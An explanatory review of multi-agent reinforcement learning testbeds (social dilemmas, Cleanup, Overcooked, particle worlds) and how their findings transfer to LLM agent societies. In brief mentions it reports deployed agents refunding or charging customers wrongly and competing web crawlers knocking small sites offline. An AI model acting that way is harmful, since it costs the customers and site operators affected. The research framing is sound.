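# What small multi-agent testbeds can and cannot show about LLM agent societies

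## Testbeds, agent societies and what it means for a result to carry over

A multi-agent testbed is a controlled environment in which researchers run several artificial agents together to learn about another setting, called the target. Many of the best-known testbeds are small. In a gridworld, agents move between the cells of a grid and choose from a few actions. In a matrix game, each agent picks one of two or three options and a table gives the payoffs. In a simulated town, the residents are language models that chat and plan their days. The target is now often an LLM agent society, a large group of LLM agents that affect one another over time. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, remembers what has happened and acts through software for the person or company that owns it.

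Suppose researchers find that agents in a gridworld stop cooperating when their number grows from four to twelve. A company is about to let several thousand LLM agents trade and schedule for different customers, and wants to know whether to worry. The gridworld result could be sound but have no bearing on the company's agents, or it could point to a problem that any group with the same incentives will run into. Which is true depends on how the two populations differ and on exactly what the company wants to conclude.

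### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of reinforcement learning environments, splits the problem into an environment and a task. The environment is a triple ⟨S, A, P⟩ of possible states, available actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The task adds a reward function R, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count, and a horizon H at which the episode ends. One maze can therefore host several tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors.

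The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. The policy typically starts close to random, so nearly everything the agent later does, whether sharing a resource or blocking a rival, results from reward in that one world.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too, so a policy that earned high reward early in training may stop doing so later. Researchers often rely on self-play, training or testing each agent with copies of itself or with its training partners. This requires few resources, but it doesn't show how an agent would perform with unfamiliar agents.

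Much of this work concerns social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had pairs of language models play it for ten rounds at a time with the standard payoffs (each cell gives the row player's points, then the column player's):

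| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, with a combined 5 points per round instead of 6. In a single round, an agent that learns from these rewards will learn to defect. Over repeated rounds, cooperating can earn more than defecting, provided that the other player's later moves depend on whether the agent cooperates.

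### How an LLM agent society differs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input, and a scaffold as the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. At each step the model writes some text, which often ends in a tool call such as a web search or a command. The scaffold runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, and this repeats until a stop condition is met. A run can take anywhere from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. The loop is much the same in a simulated world. In work like *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under survival pressure, each agent reads a description of its situation, keeps a history of events, exchanges messages with other agents and picks an action.

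LLM agents differ from a gridworld population most in where their behaviour comes from. Usually nobody has trained the model on the rewards of the world it now acts in. Its habits come from pretraining on human text, from its developer's later training on other tasks, and from the prompt. Changing the payoffs may therefore not change its behaviour. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal normally leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version it paid the responder 40 points. An agent trained on that reward would soon learn to refuse any offer below 40. Of twelve language models, only one set its threshold at 40, and another, Qwen3-8B, accepted even offers of 10. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the one that set the right threshold was the only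 one with reasoning training, so the much stronger models that companies deploy may well follow payoffs more closely. Even then, they would be working out the incentive from a description rather than learning it over many thousands of episodes.

The available actions also differ. A gridworld agent can move, collect items or perhaps zap a neighbour, while an LLM agent can promise, threaten, flatter, or pass on an instruction that another agent then follows. Its tools also let it act outside the conversation. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A gridworld map resets after each episode, but a deployed agent may keep notes for weeks, so one bad exchange can affect many later ones.

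One research team normally sets every reward in a gridworld, but deployed agents answer to different owners, who give them private and sometimes conflicting instructions. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for externally valid testbeds partly with such deployments in mind. Deployed groups can also be far larger. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, cite reports of tens of thousands of LLM agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

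Those thousands of agents may run on only a few underlying models, which makes them less varied than their number suggests. MARL researchers also sometimes share one network among all their agents. Sharing a model also makes evidence easy to overcount. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) ran groups of eight copies of one model, identical except for a private briefing document. After 30 rounds of conversation, the copies' answers to a personality questionnaire unrelated to the conversation had shifted more than those of copies that never talked. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of interacting copies is one observation, however many agents it contains. The statistical point would hold even if the answers hadn't shifted, because agents that read each other's messages share a history. A simulation with a thousand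 agents, run once, has a sample size of one for any claim about how such societies turn out.

### Internal, construct and external validity

Social scientists have long had to ask when an experiment supports a general claim. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write such a claim as "α causes β in γ": one type of event causes another under certain conditions. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Three Faces of Validity* (2021) illustrates it with an imaginary study. Four hundred students in one dormitory drink either strong coffee or decaf at 7 p.m., by random assignment, and motion sensors register 20% more movement at night among the coffee drinkers. Strictly, the study establishes only

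p(B | A & C) > p(B | not-A & C),

where A is that particular coffee, B the sensor reading and C the dormitory on that day. The headline "caffeine disrupts students' sleep" needs

p(β | α & γ) > p(β | not-α & γ),

and each replacement of a Roman letter by a Greek one requires an argument of its own.

Internal validity is whether the treatment really caused the measured difference within the study. Random assignment protects it in the coffee case. Experiments on language models can lose it in odd ways: when Zheng and colleagues repeated their test on a DeepSeek model, the runs with conversation and the runs without it used different model identifiers, as they disclose, so a change of model version could account for some of the difference. (Their main results come from a model that they ran themselves.)

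Construct validity is whether a measure captures the property it is named after. The sensors, for example, might pick up harmless twitching instead of poor sleep. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in online blogs, and a score earned that way mostly measures web search. They class this as a problem of internal validity, as usage of the terms varies. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Esterling and colleagues also apply the term to causes, since the ingredient in coffee that affects sleep might be tannins rather than caffeine. The same problem could affect the invented gridworld result. Twelve agents on a map built for four are also more crowded, and crowding might have ended their cooperation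 rather than the number of agents.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the conditions of the original study. In another imaginary example from Esterling and colleagues, a court in Riverside County, California, sends postcards that threaten absent jurors with fines, and turnout rises by 10%. The same postcard has no effect in neighboring Orange County, which is richer. The claim that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout" is therefore too broad, even though the Riverside experiment is flawless.

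The philosopher Julian Reiss (2019), in *Against external validity*, argues that framing the problem as one of external validity encourages poor reasoning about the target. This seems right to the extent that people establish a result in a testbed and only then look for places to apply it. The company with several thousand agents would do better to start with a claim about its agents and ask what evidence would bear on it. How much evidence it needs depends heavily on the kind of claim.

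### Four kinds of claim

A **possibility claim** is a claim that something can happen. One well-documented run may be enough to support it, as long as no bug or hidden instruction produced the outcome. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, in which sharp segregation can arise even if residents want only about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. This refuted the assumption that segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it didn't establish what had caused segregation in any actual city. A possibility claim gives the company a reason to look for a problem, but it carries over only if the company's agents could meet the same conditions.

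A **mechanism claim** is that a given cause produces the outcome. Supporting one takes a comparison in which only the suspected cause changes, and then further comparisons to rule out other causes. The experiment with eight copies shows why the further comparisons matter. Zheng and colleagues added up how far each copy's scores moved across five personality factors. Conversation raised that total by 0.917 in one scenario and 0.912 in another, or about 0.18 points per factor on the questionnaire's rating scale. In a further condition, copies wrote privately for the same number of model calls with no partner, and their totals rose by 0.688 and 0.713. About three quarters of the effect thus appeared without any social contact, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance with the eight social and five solo runs in each scenario. Thirty rounds of activity clearly shift the answers, but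 it is much less clear that other agents are the reason.

A **ranking claim** is that one agent or model does better than another. Researchers can rank agents correctly without understanding any mechanism, so the main extra requirement is testing with enough different partners and tasks. A mechanism can be real even if researchers have isolated it in only one setting, but "A cooperates better than B" is misleading if the order flips with different partners or tasks. This is why Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests, places agents among partners they did not train with. The comparison also has to be fair. Kirgis and colleagues note that supplying missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%, which is enough to reverse many rankings. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

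A **rate claim** is about how often or how strongly something will happen in the target. The company would probably like this kind of claim most, but a small testbed is least able to support it. An error that shifts every score by the same amount leaves a ranking intact but makes the rates wrong. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, under identical payoffs and instructions, average cooperation ranged from 0% for one model to 100% for several others. On this evidence, LLM agents have no single cooperation rate. Because agents respond to one another, the rate in a mixed group may also be far from the average of the models' rates, even when weighted by each model's share of the population. Li and Tao add that who meets whom, in what order and with what information can dominate the outcome. These are all facts about the target, so someone has to measure them there.

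### Stand-ins for people, or agents in their own right

This literature is also ambiguous about whether the target is human behaviour or the behaviour of LLM agents themselves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers traditionally built populations of artificial agents to test hypotheses about human behaviour where real experiments were difficult or costly. Many simulations with language models still use agents as stand-ins for people. Other researchers study the LLM agents themselves, because such agents now trade, negotiate and write code. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) treats these as separate research agendas, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) sets out a programme for studying the agents in their own right.

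There are serious objections to using LLM agents as human stand-ins. Li and Tao argue that an agent can produce a convincing transcript while following the wrong decision process. *Too Human to Model* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the agents are too detailed to serve as an abstract model of people and too artificial to explain them. Bin Tareaf's measurements also cast doubt on the practice. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, first-round contributions matched human data for eight of eleven models, but by the tenth round none matched. People tend to contribute less as the game goes on, while seven of the models ended up contributing more.

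That is a failure as a simulation of people, but it is a good finding about those seven models, and it may even be good news for anyone who deploys them. The standard of success depends on the target. Bin Tareaf grades findings as exploratory, robust or transferable, and after 9,115 runs none counted as transferable. But that grade requires a match with human data, so a finding that misses it could still carry over to other LLM agents. The same applies to lack of variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that LLM agents tend to act as an "average persona", with too little of the spread found in real populations. This is a defect in a simulated electorate. But if the target is several thousand agents running on two or three commercial models, the real population may be just as uniform, and adding human-like variety would make the testbed less accurate.

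## Gridworld social dilemmas: Gathering, Wolfpack and Cleanup

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects by picking one of two options. Few real situations are that simple. A fishing crew, for example, overfishes through many small decisions over a season, while watching what other crews do. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built gridworlds that keep the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma but require agents to learn how to cooperate or defect through a sequence of moves. Cooperation in these gridworlds is therefore a property of a whole policy rather than a single move, and is often a matter of degree.

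The main experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and used small neural networks that started with no knowledge, so their findings about AI agents are out of date. But researchers still run versions of these environments, now with language models as the players, and can check which of the old results carry over.

### Payoff conditions

A two-player dilemma has four payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

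1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more in total than a defector and a cooperator.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

Leibo and colleagues call T > R "greed", because defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating, and P > S "fear", because cooperating with a defector pays less than defecting too. These two inequalities separate three classic games:

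| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |

The type of dilemma affects what could fix it. Reassurance may be enough in Stag Hunt, where an agent that is confident its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does.

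In a gridworld, these payoffs depend on how the agents play and can't be read from a table, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them from trained policies. They trained some agents in versions of the game that tended to produce peaceful behaviour and others in versions that tended to produce aggression, and used these as the cooperators and the defectors. Then they repeatedly drew policies from the two sets, had them play each other for an episode and averaged the rewards. Games between two cooperators gave R, games between two defectors gave P, and mixed games gave S and T. If the four estimates meet the conditions above, the gridworld is a sequential social dilemma. The estimates describe the game together with those particular policies, so they may not apply when the players change.

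### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple reappears after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits leaves the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues varied both delays, trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured how often they fired. Agents fired more when apples came back slowly, and also when a tagged agent stayed out for longer. (The paper calls the second variable the cost of conflict, but the cost falls on the victim, and a longer absence makes a hit more valuable to the shooter.)

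Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent can be aggressive out of greed, because removing a peaceful agent leaves it alone with the apples. It can also be aggressive out of fear, because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent that faces an aggressive one never does.

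In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Raising this group bonus or widening the radius led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate: some met up first and hunted together, and others found the prey and waited for their partner. Under different settings, the estimated payoffs matched each of the three classic games.

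None of this is very surprising, since the agents mostly did what the rewards favoured. It is more informative to look at what happened when Leibo and colleagues changed the agents and left the games alone:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | more aggression | more lone captures |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | less aggression | fewer lone captures |
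| Larger neural network | more aggression | fewer lone captures |

The first row goes against the common idea that patience favours cooperation. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time now but leaves more apples for later, so a more patient agent has more reason to do it. When apples were extremely plentiful, even patient agents didn't remove rivals, because one agent couldn't have collected all the apples. To explain the second row, Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent makes it easier to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

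Network size was the parameter that had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks led to more aggression in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. Aggression in Gathering requires an agent to find and hit a moving target, while peaceful apple-picking hardly depends on the other agent. In Wolfpack, hunting together requires coordination, while a lone wolf can ignore its partner. On their account, a larger network is better able to learn the more complex behaviour, whether that is cooperating or defecting.

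A payoff matrix can't show that one option is harder to carry out than the other, so where both games reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, it treats them as the same situation. The result is therefore a counterexample to the assumption that payoffs alone determine which behaviour agents learn. The explanation is plausible but came after the result. A direct test would be to make the beam easier to aim and see whether the difference between small and large networks shrinks, but the paper reports no such test.

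*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, suggested that such models might help people understand and control the economy, traffic systems and the health of the planet. The evidence at that point came from pairs of agents whose default networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each. It supported conclusions about how reward-trained networks learn in two games, but hardly any about economies.

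### Cleanup and the Schelling diagram

Four payoffs are not enough to describe a game with more than two players, so Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used the Schelling diagram in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used it in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* to define dilemmas for any number of players. One of their two main examples was Cleanup, which later became part of the Melting Pot suite.

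Cleanup has five agents, an orchard and a body of water that slowly fills with waste. Apples are worth 1 point each. They grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level of waste they don't grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can score until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no points and takes the agent away from the orchard, while everyone benefits from the apples. Agents can also fine each other. The agent imposing the fine loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

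A Schelling diagram takes the point of view of one agent and asks what it would earn by cooperating or by defecting, given that ℓ of the others cooperate. It plots two curves against ℓ: R_c(ℓ + 1), the payoff of joining the cooperators, and R_d(ℓ), the payoff of defecting. Here is an example with invented numbers for a game like Cleanup:

| Other agents cleaning (ℓ) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
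| **Payoff if this agent cleans** | 5 | 12 | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| **Payoff if it doesn't** | 0 | 14 | 24 | 32 | 38 |

If nobody else cleans, the agent earns 5 by cleaning and 0 otherwise, so it should clean. If at least one other agent cleans, it earns more by staying in the orchard. The stable outcome is therefore a single cleaner, who earns 5 while the other four earn 14 each, for a total of 61. Four cleaners would raise the total to 126, but each of them could earn more by stopping.

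In the general definition, each player must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player alone cooperates. A player must also do better by defecting than by cooperating when many others cooperate (greed), when few do (fear), or both. The example has greed without fear. The definition has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, so the total reward can be highest with four cleaners instead of five. This makes sense for Cleanup, where some division of labour is efficient.

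The diagram also shows how hard it is to get cooperation started. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition as the smallest number of cooperators who would each do better than if everybody defected. In the invented example, that number is one. If the water needed three cleaners before any apples grew, the number would be at least three, and no agent could improve the outcome alone.

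To plot the diagram for the real game, Hughes and colleagues had to force agents into the two roles. They made free-riders by taking away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. After training, the average returns confirmed that Cleanup was a social dilemma.

### Guilt and envy as extra rewards

Ordinary reward-trained agents did badly in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues tried to fix this with a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Each agent's reward rᵢ becomes

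Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, which the paper compares to envy, and the β term is a penalty for earning more, which it compares to guilt. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At those values, an agent that is 4 points behind everyone else loses 20 points, and one that is 4 points ahead loses 0.2. Because agents in a gridworld collect apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues applied the formula to a running average of recent rewards, and let every agent observe everyone's average.

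When all five agents had the guilt term, groups learned to cooperate in Cleanup, and two of the five consistently did much of the cleaning. The envy term didn't help. In Harvest, the companion game about overuse of a shared orchard, the results were reversed. A single agent with the envy term could sustain the orchard by fining the others, although the fines wasted a great deal of reward.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalty worked largely by solving a learning problem. Free-riding brings an immediate reward but its harm comes much later, so agents learning by trial and error have trouble connecting the two. The penalty gives them an immediate signal.

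This method has serious problems for deployed agents. Agents with the guilt term were easy to exploit, so nearly the whole population needed to have it. One developer can arrange that in a gridworld, but separate owners have no obvious reason to adopt a penalty that makes their own agents exploitable, and they may not want to publish what their agents earn.

### What carries over to language models

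These studies report results about both incentives and learning dynamics. The incentives are what an agent gains or loses by cooperating, given what the others do. They come mainly from the rules of the game, so they can influence any agent that responds to payoffs in the same way. The learning dynamics are how agents acquire their behavior, in what order and how fast. These were observed in networks trained from scratch on reward, and a pretrained model may not show them.

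The incentive structure still depends partly on the players. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams at two points in the training of agents that shared an orchard, comparing agents that tagged others with agents that didn't. After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowered the returns of everyone else. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were non-taggers, an additional one raised the returns of the taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. The rules hadn't changed, but the agents had become more skilled. So it makes sense to keep the rules and estimate the diagram again with the agents being studied.

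*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a language model. Its version of Cleanup has five agents and adds a puzzle in which they must discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. GPT-6-Luna played all five agents, each prompted to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. Greed was present and fear was absent, as in the invented example above. An agent with four cooperators earned more by exploiting them than by joining them, but a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of defectors, because no apples grew when everyone defected. This is good evidence that the dilemma in Cleanup still exists when a current language model replaces small networks, though it comes from one model and three runs for each mix of roles.

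A company can use a Schelling diagram to predict where its agents will face pressure to free-ride, but not how far they will give way. Guo and colleagues also ran teams of five copies of the same model with no assigned attitude, telling each agent only that its score was the number of apples it ate. Over five rounds on the same map, four of the eight models (GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) cleaned noticeably less in later rounds and earned less as a result. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". But Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their returns high under the same rules. Some agents may hardly respond to payoffs at all, like most of the small models in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game.

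The pressure also requires each agent to have its own payoff. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had language models write one program to control every agent in Cleanup or Gathering, and notes that this made the task a scheduling problem. A company that runs all the agents in a system can often remove the dilemma in the same way, but this doesn't work when the agents have different owners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) describe a real case with separate operators, in which web crawlers competing to collect training data for language models overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline.

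The learning dynamics are a much worse guide to how LLM agents will behave. In the shared orchard of Perolat and colleagues, agents began by wandering at random, and for about 900 episodes the apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at collecting them. Then the agents became efficient, stripped the orchard and collected less than half as much as when they wandered at random. Things improved from about episode 1,500, because the agents learned to tag each other, which left fewer of them harvesting at any one time. A language model doesn't start by wandering at random, its prompt can state that a bare patch never regrows, and its training data includes writing about overfishing, so there is no reason to expect it to go through these phases.

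The network-size result shouldn't transfer directly either, since a language model can read what the beam does. But skill can still be mistaken for willingness to cooperate. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, cleaning spread to more agents over time for only one model, the small Qwen3.5-4B. This was probably because it took longer to master the tools rather than because it was becoming more cooperative.

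The old dynamics may return if someone trains a language model on the rewards of the dilemma. Piche and colleagues did this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player text games, training each agent to maximise its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model's reward started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. The other two games, which involved dividing items, also ended in greedy play. Pretraining made the models more cooperative at the start than a blank network would be, but they still ended up with the same behaviour.

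A different training rule did better. It pushes an agent towards actions that benefit its partner when the agent has recently been doing well, and away from them when it has been doing badly. Most Qwen models trained this way learned to reciprocate, although two of the eight runs still turned greedy. The 2017 dynamics therefore have little relevance to LLM agents that are only prompted, and considerably more to agents that developers fine-tune on their own earnings in a shared environment.

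## Coordination learned with fixed partners: particle worlds and Overcooked

Agents free-ride in Cleanup because each has its own payoff. If all agents share one reward, the incentive to free-ride disappears, but they can still fail because their actions don't fit together. Two people who meet in a corridor both want to get past, but they may still step to the same side. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of coordination with agents that trained together. These agents often score very well with each other, but in several well-known testbeds they did much worse with other partners.

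### Particle worlds

In a particle world, agents are discs that move around a flat space and may send signals. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested a new training method in several of these worlds. In the speaker-listener task, the speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and the listener, who doesn't know, has to go there. The reward depends on how close the listener gets to it.

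This is hard to learn because a speaker that sends a good signal still gets a low reward if the listener goes the wrong way, which teaches the speaker to avoid that signal. As always in MARL, the other agents' behavior also changes as they learn.

Lowe and colleagues built on actor-critic learning, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. They gave each agent a critic that takes as input the observations and actions of all agents. One agent's action alone may not be enough to predict the next state, but given the current state and every agent's action, the probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), stays the same however the policies change. This gives the critic a stable target. After training, the agents no longer need the critics, and each acts on its own observations.

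With this method, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for the same kind of learner with separate critics. With four other standard methods, the listener reached it in 13.6% to 24.8% of episodes, and typically ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks.

In predator-prey, three slower predators chase a faster prey and earn reward for touching it. These are the average touches per episode:

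| Predators trained with | Prey trained with | Prey 30% faster | Prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-information critic | Shared-information critic | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| Shared-information critic | Separate critic | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| Separate critic | Shared-information critic | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| Separate critic | Separate critic | 9.4 | 0.321 |

Lowe and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 16.1 and 10.3, but that comparison changes both the predators and the prey. Against the better-trained prey, the new method's predators lead the older method's by only 11.0 to 10.3, and they do worse than the older method's when that prey is twice as fast as the predators. Each condition had only three training runs, so some of these differences could be noise, but the ranking of the two kinds of predator seems to depend on which prey they chase.

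Lowe and colleagues recognized that an agent can also overfit to its competitors, doing well against them but failing when they change strategy. To counter this, they trained each agent as an ensemble of two or three policies and picked one at random for each episode, so that every agent faced more varied opposition. In a task where an adversary has to work out which landmark is the target, an adversary with an ensemble spent 5.55 frames at the target, against 4.25 for one with a single policy. The scores were closer, at 4.44 and 4.10, when the opponents had ensembles too. These tests varied only the competitors, and teammates always used matching policies, so the results don't show that ensembles help an agent work with an unfamiliar teammate.

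### Invented signalling codes

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), agents in a particle world developed a code. Each agent had a private goal, which could be to get another agent to go to a certain landmark. Agents could use up to 20 symbols with no preset meaning. After training, symbols stood for actions, landmark colours and agents, so a message could be "go to" followed by "green". The action usually came first, because the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. Average reward in testing was −0.39 with symbols and −0.92 without them (closer to zero is better). When Mordatch and Abbeel removed the symbols but let agents see each other, agents pointed with their gaze or led the way instead.

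All the agents ran the same policy, so the code only had to work between copies. Making the code resemble language also took some engineering, including a penalty on using many different symbols. Without such measures, a code can fail on new cases. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents that each had 64 symbols solved every case they had trained on but only 25.6% of new ones. In a more restricted setting, they developed a code with reusable parts and solved 74.4% of new cases.

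LLM agents don't face this problem because they already agree on what words like "green" mean. Findings about how agents invent codes from scratch therefore have little bearing on LLM agent societies. But a shared language doesn't supply every convention agents need, such as which of two agents should go left.

### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the best-known test of this problem from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small gridworld kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. Each game lasts 400 steps and uses one of five kitchen layouts.

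Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play, some in a small population of agents that practised with each other, and some with a model of human play. To build this model, they recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each layout and trained a network on half of the data to imitate the players. They trained a separate imitator on the other half and used it as the test partner.

The self-play agents did extremely well together but far worse with the human model, where they struggled even to match an agent that copied human play. Agents trained with the human model did much better. In one layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

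Self-play has produced superhuman players of competitive games like Go, but there an opponent's mistakes help you, whereas a partner's mistakes hurt you. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a path that would give a reward of 8 if its partner played perfectly, but the partner doesn't, and both get 1.

The evidence from real people supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Sixty people each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained on human data did better than the other two types in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Their overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01), but that result excludes 41 games that were incomplete or in which the person made no real effort to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage falls just short of significance (p = .06). Carroll and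 colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller with real people because they, unlike the imitator, learned to work around the agent's habits.

### Better partners, and a doubt about the test

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without recording any human games for training. They trained 32 agents in separate self-play runs and saved copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Then they trained a new agent to work with all of these copies, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained on a human model (p < 0.001), and people preferred it as a partner.

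When paired with a model that imitated human play, agents trained with the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, against 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left out the half-trained and untrained partners. The 32 fully trained partners that remained could already differ in their conventions. An untrained partner has no convention, but it acts more or less at random, so it can stand in the agent's way or leave tomatoes in odd places.

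This fits a later finding by Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) in *OvercookedV2*. They added states that an agent might meet with an unknown partner to self-play training, and concluded that agents fail with new partners largely because they have never seen such states. If so, the agent in the ring-shaped kitchen may fail because it has never met a partner walking counterclockwise, rather than because it is committed to walking clockwise. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers, and built a harder version in which experience of a wide range of states isn't enough.

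Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because a planning program that can handle any state also did badly with the imitated human. But they attribute much of that drop to the program expecting its partner to move more efficiently than people do, which is a wrong assumption about the partner rather than a clash of conventions. The low scores are real, but at least three different problems can produce them.

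Other work also trains agents to cooperate with new partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent against deliberately different conventions. With 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent narrowly beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varies the kitchens instead of the partners, using randomly generated layouts. Training with varied partners has limits, though, if they all pursue the same reward. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to cook tomato soup, but a Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless.

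### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

A team can also score well with hardly any coordination. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one army unit, and the team fights units run by the game's built-in AI. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only the time step and their own identity number. Without information about enemies or teammates, the agents could learn only a schedule of moves. They still won as often as agents with normal vision on several maps, and failed to learn any good policy on only four of the 14.

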